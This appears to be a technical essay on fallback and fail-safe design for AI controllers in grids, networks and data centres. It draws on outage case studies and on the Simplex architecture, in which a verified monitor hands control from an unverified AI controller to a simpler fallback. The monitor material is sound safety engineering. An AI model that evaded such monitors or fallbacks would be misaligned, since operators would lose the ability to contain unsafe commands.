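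Holding the last setting is safer than holding the last reading, as the loss of a meter shows. Suppose a factory with solar panels may export up to 60 kilowatts and uses 20 itself, so its panels may produce up to 80. If the meter freezes at 62, a feedback controller will keep cutting production because the reading never falls. If it freezes at 58, the controller will keep raising production past the limit. SMA's *Fallback Behavior*, a manual for a solar controller, describes a simple remedy. When the meter link fails, the controller stops using feedback and applies the limit directly to the inverters. The panels would then produce 60 kilowatts, and the factory would export 40. It loses 20 kilowatts of production but cannot exceed its export limit.

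### Local control, less output, or none

Many inverters can already regulate themselves. The CSIP guide describes built-in curves that set output according to the measured voltage, so that an inverter produces less when the voltage is too high. The utility can adjust the curves remotely, but the inverter needs no link to follow them. Spain's wind and solar plants lacked a similar response in 2025. The curves still require correct settings, and Bletchly's laboratory tests found equipment whose reactive power did not comply with the rules. Local control can also miss problems elsewhere, because the voltage at a house may be normal while a line several kilometres away is overloaded.

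The O-RAN specifications for mobile networks divide the work similarly. The intelligent controller tunes the base stations, but each station schedules its own calls and data, so it should keep serving phones if the controller fails. However, the controller's last changes may stay in place after they stop being useful. For example, if it switches off some antennas at night to save energy and then loses its link at five in the morning, the antennas stay off through the morning rush unless the instruction expires. Alves and colleagues add that moving computing to local sites creates new coordination and security problems.

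Reducing output can extend the age limit. In the earlier example of the line at 90%, if the controller can remove 30 points of load by slowing car charging, and there are no meter errors or delays, it can wait 10 minutes and then remove one point a minute. This keeps the line within its limit until minute 40, which may be long enough for someone to repair the link.

Stopping is the easiest behaviour to build, but when Waymo's driverless cars stalled at junctions during a blackout, they caused the same kind of trouble as the British trains had in 2019. A controller should stop only when continuing is more dangerous than the harm stopping would do to those who depend on it, and the designer has to work out in advance when that is the case.

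### Failing open and failing closed

Some AI systems check other people's requests instead of controlling equipment. If such a check breaks, the system can fail open, letting everything through, or fail closed, blocking everything. (Electrical engineers may find these terms confusing, because an open circuit breaker blocks the current.)

On 18 November 2025, a machine-learning filter failed in two different ways at once at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The filter's model gives each request a score that websites can use to block bots. It reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to tell bots from people, which Cloudflare replaces every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates, taking it from its usual 60 or so features to more than the 200 the software had room for (Cloudflare, 2025).

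The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, a customer used. The new version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, as though every visitor were a bot. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore blocked people too, while those that ignored it were unaffected.

Nobody had chosen either outcome. The new proxy failed closed because its code did not handle the error. The old proxy turned a missing score into a meaningful number, so each customer's rules determined whether the site failed open or closed. The old proxy made the same mistake as a system that replaces a missing frequency reading with zero. This mistake is harder to detect than a crash because the software reports no fault.

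An automated test detected trouble at 11:31 UTC, but engineers were not confident of the cause until about 13:37. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file sent to the network every five minutes could be good or bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. The company's status page, hosted elsewhere, happened to go down too, which strengthened that suspicion. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers restored an older file.

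Cloudflare's email filter degraded much better. When it lost a source of information about senders' reputations, it caught less spam but kept delivering mail.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, identifies two places where a sensible default would probably have spared customers. The program reading the file could have fallen back on validated values, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the bot module failed. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* completion report (2026), the company's software now keeps the last good configuration if it can, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is none, it fails open or closed, as engineers have decided for that case, and the bot detector now fails open.

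Infrastructure operators may need to make this choice for each action rather than for each component. Suppose the program that checks every command from the substation agent against the lines' limits crashes. Blocking a command to connect more customers is reasonable, because those customers can wait. Blocking a command to shed load while the frequency is falling could bring down the whole grid. The operator could let the agent shed load up to a fixed amount and leave any further shedding to the automatic relays.

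### A protective rule that made an outage harder to fix

Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram disappeared from the internet for about five and a half hours on 4 October 2021. According to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*, the outage began when a mistaken command during maintenance got past auditing tools and disconnected the network between the company's data centres.

A protective rule then made Facebook's name servers unreachable. These servers tell browsers and apps which numerical address belongs to a name such as facebook.com, and other networks can reach a name server only while it advertises a route to itself. Under the rule, a server that could not contact the data centres automatically withdrew its route. This works well when a single server is faulty, because users are sent to a healthy one instead. That day every server lost contact at once, so they all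 withdrew their routes, although the servers themselves were still working.

*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx of Cloudflare, describes what Cloudflare saw from outside. Apps kept retrying and people kept reloading pages, so name-lookup services around the world received 30 times as many queries as usual. Cloudflare's service coped, but the extra load could have slowed unrelated websites.

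How much the rule added to the outage is debatable. Facebook would have been largely unusable with its data centres cut off, even if its name servers had kept answering. But the rule removed a working part of the system and pushed load onto companies that had nothing to do with the fault.

The rule did not distinguish a local fault from a shared one. If one server in fifty loses contact, the fault is probably local. If all fifty lose contact in the same minute, withdrawing them cannot help, because no healthy server remains to take over. A server that has lost its links may be unable to tell whether the others have too, so the designer can exempt a few servers from the rule. AI controllers that switch themselves off when they cannot reach their model need a similar exemption, or a local mode that makes switching off unnecessary.

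### Amazon's case against fallback

Some engineers would avoid fallbacks altogether. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never uses them. Gabrielson's 2019 blog post of the same name traces the argument to a 2006 internal paper, *Modes Considered Harmful*.

His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon had begun to show delivery times beside its products, sometimes 25 or more to a page. The times came from a supply-chain database that could not handle so many queries, so each web server kept copies in a cache, a fast temporary store. If its cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

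That worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. If they had been answering 95% of the queries, for example, the database would suddenly have received 20 times its normal load. The database locked up, and the whole website went down because every web server was waiting for it. Amazon's warehouses around the world stopped too, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no delivery times.

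Gabrielson objects that a fallback runs so rarely that its faults can stay hidden for years, and the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. Tests seldom reproduce the conditions that trigger it, such as many machines failing together. The fallback also adds load to a system already in trouble. Gabrielson also argues that if the fallback were more reliable, the company would use it all the time.

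He prefers to put the effort into making the normal path more reliable, or to return an error and let the calling program try again. Another option is to send data before anyone needs it. Amazon's cloud servers receive their security credentials in advance, and the credentials stay valid for many hours, so an interruption in delivery does no immediate harm. If two paths are unavoidable, he would run both continuously so that neither is a surprise.

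Engineers at the delivery company DoorDash, by contrast, argue that when the communication link is down, retrying or switching to another copy of a service cannot help, and only a different path will work. Amazon's own AWS cloud guidance, *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, also recommends designs that survive a lost dependency, for example by queuing customers' requests until the database returns.

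The objection to fallback is even weaker for physical systems. A website can return an error, but a battery always has some output, even if it is zero, and the grid responds to it. Refusing to choose a fallback means accepting whatever the equipment does. Gabrielson concedes that fallback is sometimes necessary, giving the example of an airport whose display boards have failed. Staff have to write the flights on whiteboards, even though this is error-prone, because passengers still need to find their gates.

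Gabrielson's criticisms still help show which fallbacks to trust. A stored schedule is like the credentials sent in advance, because the device also uses it on ordinary days. If a voltage curve runs all the time and the AI controller only adjusts it, there is no hidden second mode to fail. Suddenly returning to a rarely used default is much more like Amazon's database queries, and Queensland's results suggest that it fails in similar ways. Where a default is unavoidable, Gabrielson advises using it as often as possible in normal operation. For example, a utility could cancel the schedule for a small group of homes each week and check on their meters that they settle at 1.5 kilowatts.

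## Build the switch to a simpler controller

An AI controller can receive accurate, fresh readings and still issue a dangerous command. Checks on its inputs won't catch that, and nobody can test a large neural network in every state that a damaged grid might reach. The Simplex architecture works around this by letting an unverified controller run the equipment only while a simpler, verified controller could still take over and keep everything safe.

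### Two controllers and a monitor

Sha (2001) set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program proved correct and a fast one too complicated to verify. The system runs the fast program with a deadline and checks that the result is in order, which takes much less time than sorting. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the data instead.

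A command to a generator is harder to check, because there may be no test for whether it is correct. But a monitor can predict the state the command would lead to, and reject the command if the simple controller could not recover from that state. The monitor lets every other command through, including poor ones, so Simplex protects safety but does little for efficiency.

The architecture has three parts:

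- The AI controller runs the equipment most of the time. Nobody has to verify it.
- The fallback is simple enough to verify. It may waste energy or serve fewer customers.
- The monitor switches from the AI controller to the fallback while the fallback can still recover the system. Engineers have to verify the monitor too.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback does not have to offer the same functions as the controller it replaces. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) suggests that city traffic lights fall back to fixed timings that give pedestrians a turn in every phase, and that power systems fall back to rotating cuts that spare clinics and lifts. Operators would first validate both fallbacks in drills and simulations.

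Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a simpler secondary controller. The secondary controller uses control rules from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that these rules can handle. Reusing the 747's rules partly addresses Gabrielson's complaint that fallbacks run too rarely for anyone to trust them, although their service record comes from a different aircraft.

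Engineers also have to verify that faults in the AI controller cannot corrupt or delay the fallback. For instance, if the two share a computer and the AI controller fills the computer's memory, the fallback may start too late.

### The recoverable set

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, call a state recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. If x is a state and U is the set of unsafe states, the recoverable set is

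R = {x : if the fallback takes over at x, the state never enters U}

A state can be safe for the moment and still lie outside R. For example, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour ten metres from a wall has not crashed, but it cannot brake in time to avoid hitting it.

The monitor examines each command u that the AI controller proposes. Let η be the time until the next check, and let Reach be all the states that the command could lead to. The monitor switches if

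Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅ or Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R

The first condition covers commands that could make the system unsafe before the next check. The second covers commands that might leave the system in a state from which the fallback can't recover it. If neither condition holds, the system stays safe until the next check and the fallback can still recover it then, so the same reasoning applies again. If the predictions are right, a system that starts in R therefore stays safe however bad the AI controller's commands are.

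Working out R is the difficult part. Damare and colleagues use a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall from positive to negative while the fallback is in control. Every state with a positive value is recoverable, but the function may miss some recoverable states, in which case the monitor will switch earlier than necessary. They tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own. A neural network regulated voltage, and the fallback was droop control, a standard method that adjusts an inverter's voltage and frequency in proportion to its power. The grid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network.

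Some good fallback controllers are too complicated to verify beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. This widens the choice of fallback, but the checks have to finish in time during an emergency.

### When to switch on a filling tank

Suppose an AI controller fills a water tank when electricity is cheap. The limit is 100 units, and the level can rise by at most 2 a minute. Detecting a problem and switching to the fallback takes 3 minutes. The level then rises by another 4 units before the fallback takes hold, because the inlet valve closes slowly. The monitor must switch at

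100 − 4 − (2 × 3) = 90

The fallback can recover from any level up to 96, so the recoverable set runs from 0 to 96. The monitor has to act at 90 because the level may reach 96 before the fallback has control. If the monitor acted only at 96, the level could reach 106.

A slower communication link lowers the switching level:

| Time to detect and switch | Switching level |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 95 |
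| 3 minutes | 90 |
| 10 minutes | 76 |
| 20 minutes | 56 |
| 48 minutes | 0 |

With a 10-minute delay, the AI controller can store 14 fewer units of cheaply pumped water than with a 3-minute delay, so the operator has to pump those units at a more expensive hour. With a 48-minute delay, the AI controller can never safely have control. As with the fastest likely rise, the designer should use the longest delay the link may produce under stress.

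The cheapest improvement is often to move the monitor and the fallback to the tank and leave only the AI controller in the distant data centre. A faster valve would also help, because if it halved the final rise to 2 units, the monitor could wait until the level reached 92 before switching to the fallback.

The checks take time. For mobile networks, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that deciding, checking and carrying out a command must together fit within one control cycle. If the cycle lasts one second, the model takes 600 milliseconds to decide and the equipment takes 250 milliseconds to respond, the monitor has 150 milliseconds left. That may be enough to compare a few numbers with their limits, but not to simulate a whole network.

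### Giving control back to the AI

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control for good once it has taken over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). That is simple, but one brief disturbance leaves the operator with the less capable controller until somebody intervenes, much as the British trains in 2019 had to wait for a technician. The paper's own design can switch back automatically.

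With a single threshold at 90, the tank's two controllers would keep swapping. The fallback lowers the level to 89, the AI controller returns and fills the tank to 90, and the monitor switches to the fallback again. Each swap wears the valve and uses up some of the safety margin.

A second, lower threshold prevents this. If the AI controller gets control back only when the level falls to 70, the tank needs at least 10 minutes of filling at full speed to reach 90 again. Damare and colleagues use a similar rule, which returns control to the AI controller only if the system would probably stay within its limits for several more control steps. Their rule also gives a threshold of 70 for the tank if the designer treats 90 as the limit, checks the level once a minute and requires 10 steps, and the level is changing by 2 a minute.

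Reaching the second threshold does not ensure that the original problem is over. The tank might reach 70 in ten minutes while the AI controller is still using a faulty forecast. So the design also needs a waiting time, during which the level must stay below 70 and the AI controller's proposed commands must pass the monitor's checks. The wait should be longer than a command takes to affect the readings. Otherwise, a controller may act again before the readings reflect its last change.

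Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, measured how much waiting helps on a working 5G test system with simulated radio. One agent enlarged a service's share of the network's capacity to reduce delays, while another cut the total capacity to save energy. Each behaved well alone, but together they undid each other's changes. The researchers then blocked changes to any setting that an agent had altered very recently, making the wait longer than the time a change took to appear in the measurements. They also blocked changes that were too small to matter or that broke fixed limits. The repeated swings shrank from 8.4 to 0.4 of the 51 blocks of radio capacity, but the service that the first agent was protecting met its delay target no more often than before.

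The test supports using a waiting time but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it, because these agents acted side by side instead of taking turns and the test combined several restrictions. If the monitor switches to the fallback several times in an hour, the safest rule is probably to leave the fallback in control until a person has looked at the cause.

### The backup that stopped on the same flight plan

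On 28 August 2023, the UK's air traffic control company, NATS, lost the system that reads airlines' flight plans and extracts the British part of each route for controllers. The system had a backup in a separate room, with its own power supply and data feed. The main system and the backup both stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving the same flight plan, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

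The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. In it, DVL stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, but DVL is also the code for Deauville in France. When the software searched the plan for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, it selected DVL as if it were Deauville, so the aircraft appeared to leave the UK before it arrived. The primary system disconnected itself to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan, and disconnected itself too.

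Staff had to enter plans by hand and managed about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. The review found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure, but the failure disrupted the journeys of over 700,000 passengers and others. Whenever engineers reconnected the system, the message queue sent it the same plan, which stopped it again. The engineers needed four hours and the manufacturer's help to break the cycle.

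NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, said the backup was mainly for hardware failures. Developing and checking a second, different program would be expensive, so NATS does this only for its most critical systems, such as radar. A cheaper precaution would have been to withhold from the backup any plan that had just stopped the primary, and the manufacturer agreed in hindsight that the design should have done so. That is hard, though, because NATS said the software could not tell whether one plan or many were faulty, and dropping a plan can corrupt later updates to it.

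If an unusual alarm message makes one copy of an AI model misread the situation, a second copy that receives the same message could fail in the same way.

### Different code can share the same mistakes

Writing the backup separately helps less than one might expect. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the computer accepts the majority's answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million tests. The versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

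If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in 100 million. But if a tenth of the inputs that cause the first program to fail also cause the second to fail, both will fail on one input in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often. Course notes from the University of Washington conclude that extra versions of a program may add some reliability but do not multiply it.

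Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently in systems that need extremely high reliability.

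The question has come up again because language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Versions written by one model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 people, because the same training produced them all.

Knight and Leveson's programmers all had to solve the same problem, so they could all make mistakes on its hard parts. A Simplex fallback differs from the main controller in a more useful way because it has an easier problem to solve. On the tank, the AI controller has to predict tomorrow's electricity prices and water use, while the fallback has to close a valve at the right time. The fallback does not use prices, so an error in the price forecast cannot affect it.

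However, both still depend on the level gauge. If it sticks at 70, the AI controller will keep filling the tank, and a monitor that reads the same gauge will never switch, however carefully engineers have verified its code. A separate float switch at 90 would provide an independent check, as long as it has its own wiring to the valve.

### Recent results with learned controllers

Most recent tests on power systems are simulations, and they use different monitors. *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (2026) uses a safety layer that changes an unsafe command as little as it can, instead of switching controllers. Under severe swings in renewable power, the layer kept a microgrid's voltage within limits and prevented its supercapacitor, a fast energy store, from charging or discharging too far. The layer predicts the microgrid's behaviour from measured responses, so a designer does not need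 to know the details of each component.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) switches from the learned controller to a conventional optimisation when the controller's uncertainty is high. The optimisation finds the cheapest setting within the network's limits. Switching on uncertainty needs no recoverable set, but uncertainty measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how dangerous it is, and the controller can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. The fallback also plans only one step ahead.

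Planning one step ahead can be too little, as Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, found on a 14-junction test grid. The learned controller could disconnect lines, and a check simulated the next step and rejected actions that would overload the grid. After forced line outages, the average results were:

| Design | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line load | Rejected actions per run |
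|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% of limit | 0 |
| With the check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| With the check and a two-level controller | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check tripled the survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits, probably because it replaced rejected actions with doing nothing, which cannot relieve an overloaded line. In Simplex terms, nobody had shown that the grid was recoverable under that fallback. The two-level design, in which a learned policy first chose a goal for the grid's layout, did much better because it rarely proposed a bad action. On a larger grid, all the designs survived to the end, including the one with no check, so that test shows little about the check's value.

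*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) used a conventional controller as the fallback, which is closer to Simplex. On a 140-junction model of the north-eastern North American grid, a neural network proposed new settings for 48 generators every tenth of a second. One check covered line loads, voltages and the speed of changes, and another predicted the grid's frequency over the next second. If a proposal failed either check, the conventional controller set the generators instead.

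In the main test, the fallback was in use for 0.78% of steps. The model grid had unusually low inertia, so its spinning machines stored less energy to slow changes in frequency. When Shamseldein restored the original inertia, which should make the grid easier to control, the fallback was in use 99.9% of the time. He explains that the network had learned on the low-inertia grid. But he also reports varying the inertia in the training data over a range that includes the original value, so the explanation seems incomplete.

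The frequency stayed at 60 hertz throughout, partly because the simulator itself balanced supply and demand. An operator watching only the frequency would not have known that the AI controller was contributing almost nothing. The share of time that the fallback is in control should therefore have its own display and alarm.

The study leaves the conditions most relevant to a cascade untested. Of 20 simulated line failures, 19 gave no result because the power-flow solver failed. Shamseldein leaves delayed and corrupted measurements to future work. The frequency check also models the whole grid as one machine, so it cannot detect regions swinging against each other.

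### When the model no longer fits the plant

All these designs predict what the equipment will do next, and a failure nearby can make the prediction wrong. Suppose a pump at a neighbouring waterworks stops and its water flows into the tank, so that the level can rise by 5 a minute instead of 2. If the valve closes no faster than before, the final rise grows from 4 to 10 units. The monitor should now switch at

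100 − 10 − (5 × 3) = 75

If the monitor still switches at 90, the level will reach 105 before the fallback has control. The code of the monitor and the fallback has no errors, but their proof was for a different tank.

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) describes this weakness and adds a second monitor, which estimates how far the equipment's behaviour has departed from the model. If the difference is too large, the monitor switches to a fallback that can tolerate such changes, even if the current state still looks safe. On the tank, it would detect a rise of 5 units in a minute when the model allows only 2. That would be soon enough at a level of 60, but too late at 88.

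Their guarantee also holds only if failures change the equipment's behaviour within known bounds, some minimum time passes between failures, and the sensors and actuators keep working. A cascade can break all of these conditions. In Spain in 2025, two losses of more than 700 megawatts of generation came one second apart.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead builds the recoverable set during operation, to suit current conditions. The method relies on models that designers have identified beforehand, so they still have to include the neighbour's pump in those models.

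When there are only a few known neighbours, a designer can do much of this by hand, by working out a switching level for each important failure in a neighbouring system. The tank's monitor would switch at 90 while the neighbouring waterworks reports that its pump is running, and at 75 if the pump or the reports stop. The AI controller should also keep the tank below 75 whenever that failure is likely, such as during a storm, because lowering the threshold doesn't help if the tank is already at 88.

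The fallback needs the same scrutiny. If the blackout that stops the neighbour's pump also cuts power to the tank's electric inlet valve, the fallback cannot close the valve, and no water level is recoverable while water keeps flowing in. A valve that springs shut when it loses power would solve this problem.

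## Keep many controllers from reacting in the same way

A valve that springs shut in a power cut is a good fallback for one water tank. If a water company fits these valves to ten thousand tanks, they will all close together in a blackout, and when the power returns, ten thousand pumps will start together to refill the tanks. Each tank is safe, but the grid has to supply all the pumps at once. A designer who chooses a fallback for one controller therefore also has to work out what happens when every copy uses it within the same few seconds.

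### One charger and a million

A home charger for an electric car draws about 7 kilowatts. After a power cut, it can sensibly resume charging as soon as the supply returns, and nobody else on the street will notice. If a million chargers do so together, demand jumps by

1,000,000 × 7 kilowatts = 7,000 megawatts

Britain's grid standard sets 1,800 megawatts as the largest single loss of supply to plan for. A jump in demand upsets the balance as much as an equal loss of supply, and the jump from the chargers would be almost four times that figure. NESO, the British grid operator, sets out each year which frequency risks it protects against. It began doing this after the power cut of August 2019, according to the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) from Ofgem, the energy regulator.

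Suppose instead that each charger waits for a random time of up to 10 minutes. Demand then rises by

7,000 megawatts ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 12 megawatts a second

About 1,667 chargers start in an average second, and chance typically changes that number by only about 41, or 0.3 megawatts, so demand rises smoothly even though the chargers don't communicate with each other. The first 1,800 megawatts take two and a half minutes to arrive, which gives batteries and fast power stations time to respond. But the operator still has to find 7,000 megawatts by the end of the 10 minutes, and if it can't, a delay only postpones the shortage.

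In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require such a delay, with a default maximum of 600 seconds. Chargers must also allow the maximum to be changed remotely, including to 1,800 seconds, which would slow the rise to about 4 megawatts a second. The delay applies whenever charging would start or its rate would change, so it applies when a cheap tariff begins as well as when power returns after a cut. But owners can cancel it, and it does not apply while a charger is providing "response" services, in which it changes its demand to help the grid. If 26% of the million chargers started charging at the same moment without the delay, they alone would add more than 1,800 megawatts.

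Fleets of that size already exist. Kraken's virtual power plant is one, although not all of it is necessarily on the British grid.

Testing a single charger cannot reveal the problem, and even comparing two might not. Suppose each of the million chargers is on half the time, so that its demand typically differs from its average by 3.5 kilowatts. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them and N is their number, the total typically differs from its average by

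3.5 kilowatts × √(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

With no correlation, that is 3.5 megawatts. With a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in a pair of chargers, it is 350 megawatts. If all the chargers switch together, it is 3,500 megawatts. The figure rises so sharply because independent differences mostly cancel out, whereas even a weak common influence adds up across the fleet.

### Equipment that counts voltage dips

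On 28 September 2016, storms brought down transmission lines in South Australia and caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. According to AEMO, the Australian grid operator, nine wind farms then cut their output by 456 megawatts in under seven seconds. That was about a quarter of the state's demand. The turbines at eight of the nine were set to ride through only a certain number of dips within two minutes.

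The link to the neighbouring state of Victoria took on the missing power, exceeded its limit and disconnected. The frequency collapsed, and about 850,000 customers lost power. AEMO concluded that South Australia would have stayed connected if the wind farms had kept generating. AEMO had not known about the wind farms' limit, because the wind farms had not included it in the information they supplied before connecting. Operators have since changed the settings.

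Such a limit is reasonable for one turbine, since riding through a dip strains the machinery. But repeated dips from a storm affect every wind farm nearby, so turbines with similar limits reach those limits at almost the same time.

Data centres in northern Virginia had much the same rule eight years later. At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that the line's automatic equipment then tried three times from each end to reconnect it. Each attempt met the same fault, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protection cleared the fault correctly each time, but about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load still moved to backup power.

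Many of the data centres counted dips and typically switched to their own supply after three within a minute, staying on it until staff reconnected them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this rule "3 strikes you're out". When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. For each owner, the switch was a success because the computers kept running.

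With less demand, frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7% above normal. Neither was dangerous, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks. The reconnection attempts and the counting rule had each worked as designed, but together they disconnected the data centres, and no one company controlled both.

### What has changed since Virginia

The same area lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand again in February 2025, and far more on 22 July 2026. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, reports that a line fault made 2,970 megawatts of data centres switch to backup power. The lost demand raised the voltage, which made another 1,099 megawatts switch. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. This resembles the voltage loop in Spain in 2025, with data centres disconnecting instead of generators. PJM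 restored the balance within nine minutes.

By then NERC had moved from advice to orders, though only for the companies it regulates. In May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert. *Recent NERC Action on Large Load Report* (2026), from New York's reliability council (NYSRC), lists seven essential actions and 33 questions, with reports due by 3 August. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that one action is to obtain each site's protection settings and study how the site would respond to faults. That would provide the information AEMO lacked in 2016.

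NERC's standards do not yet cover data centres. On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for them by the end of the year. The drafts passed their final industry ballot in October and would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts on high-voltage lines (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM does not expect NERC's minimum requirements for staying connected through a voltage dip until 2027. In the meantime, it has asked FERC to approve its own rules to keep data centres connected (PJM, 2026).

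An AI controller can recreate this problem with a setting that nobody thinks of as protection. For example, "Switch to the fallback after three failed messages" is also a counting rule. If ten thousand controllers have this rule and share a network, a network fault that makes each of them lose three messages will switch them all.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

The Virginia data centres stayed off the grid because their owners had set them up to be reconnected manually. A system can also get stuck without anyone intending it, when its own attempts to recover keep it overloaded. Bronson and colleagues named this a "metastable failure" in 2021.

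Suppose a server runs the model for many substation agents. It can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. An agent that gets no answer within 10 seconds tries again, up to twice. If the server stalls for a minute, it receives 80 requests a second for the first 10 seconds, 160 for the next 10 because of the retries, and 240 after that. By the end of the minute, 12,000 requests are waiting.

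The server then recovers and works through the queued requests in order. The last request has to wait two minutes, but its agent gave up after 10 seconds, so the server is working at full speed on answers that no agent will use. Every new request also waits too long and fails, so the agents keep sending 240 a second to a server that can handle 100, and the queue keeps growing even though the server has recovered.

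The server is already running at full speed, so restoring its speed cannot end the overload. Engineers can empty the queue or cut new requests to below 33 a second, since each failing request arrives three times. On ordinary days, a server that receives 80 requests a second answers as promptly as one that receives 30, but only the server receiving 30 will recover from a stall without help.

Amazon's cloud business had a failure of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025, in its data centres in northern Virginia. Amazon's account begins with the software that maintains the network address of DynamoDB, a database on which many of its other services depend. One program writes plans that list the addresses in use, and three copies of another program apply them, so that the work can continue if one copy fails.

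That night one copy was unusually slow. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, a newer one had taken effect, and it overwrote that one. A second copy was meanwhile deleting old plans, including the one the slow copy had just applied. This left the database's name with no addresses, and the automation could not correct the mistake. Engineers restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours.

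Recovery took another 11 hours. A program that manages Amazon's physical servers has to renew a short-term claim, or lease, on each of them, and it stores its records in DynamoDB. Many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back in the queue. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. After nearly two hours, they limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which emptied the queues.

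New servers then had to wait for their network settings because of another backlog. Automatic health checks marked some of them as faulty before the settings arrived and removed them from service, then put them back after the next check. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic removal.

None of this required a language model, but agents that rely on a hosted model can cause the same kind of backlog. Agents can also overload people, as when Waymo's stalled cars sent requests to remote staff.

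### Language-model agents that read the same message

Turbines and chargers that follow the same fixed rule will act alike. A language model's answers vary, so a group of agents might spread out without help. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, using 50 agents running on a small GPT model. Each day, every agent chose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so an even split gave 60 minutes.

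When agents received a daily message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, their average trip took 64 minutes. Adding a warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch to that road raised the average to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents chose the crowded road. With a split of 47 to 3, an agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs. Two other model families shifted in the same direction, but less completely, and groups of people stayed close to an even split.

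Warning only some of the agents worked much better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when no agent received the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all did. The unwarned agents received the previous day's travel times. This suggests that operators should treat a broadcast to a fleet as a control action whose effect depends on how many agents receive it.

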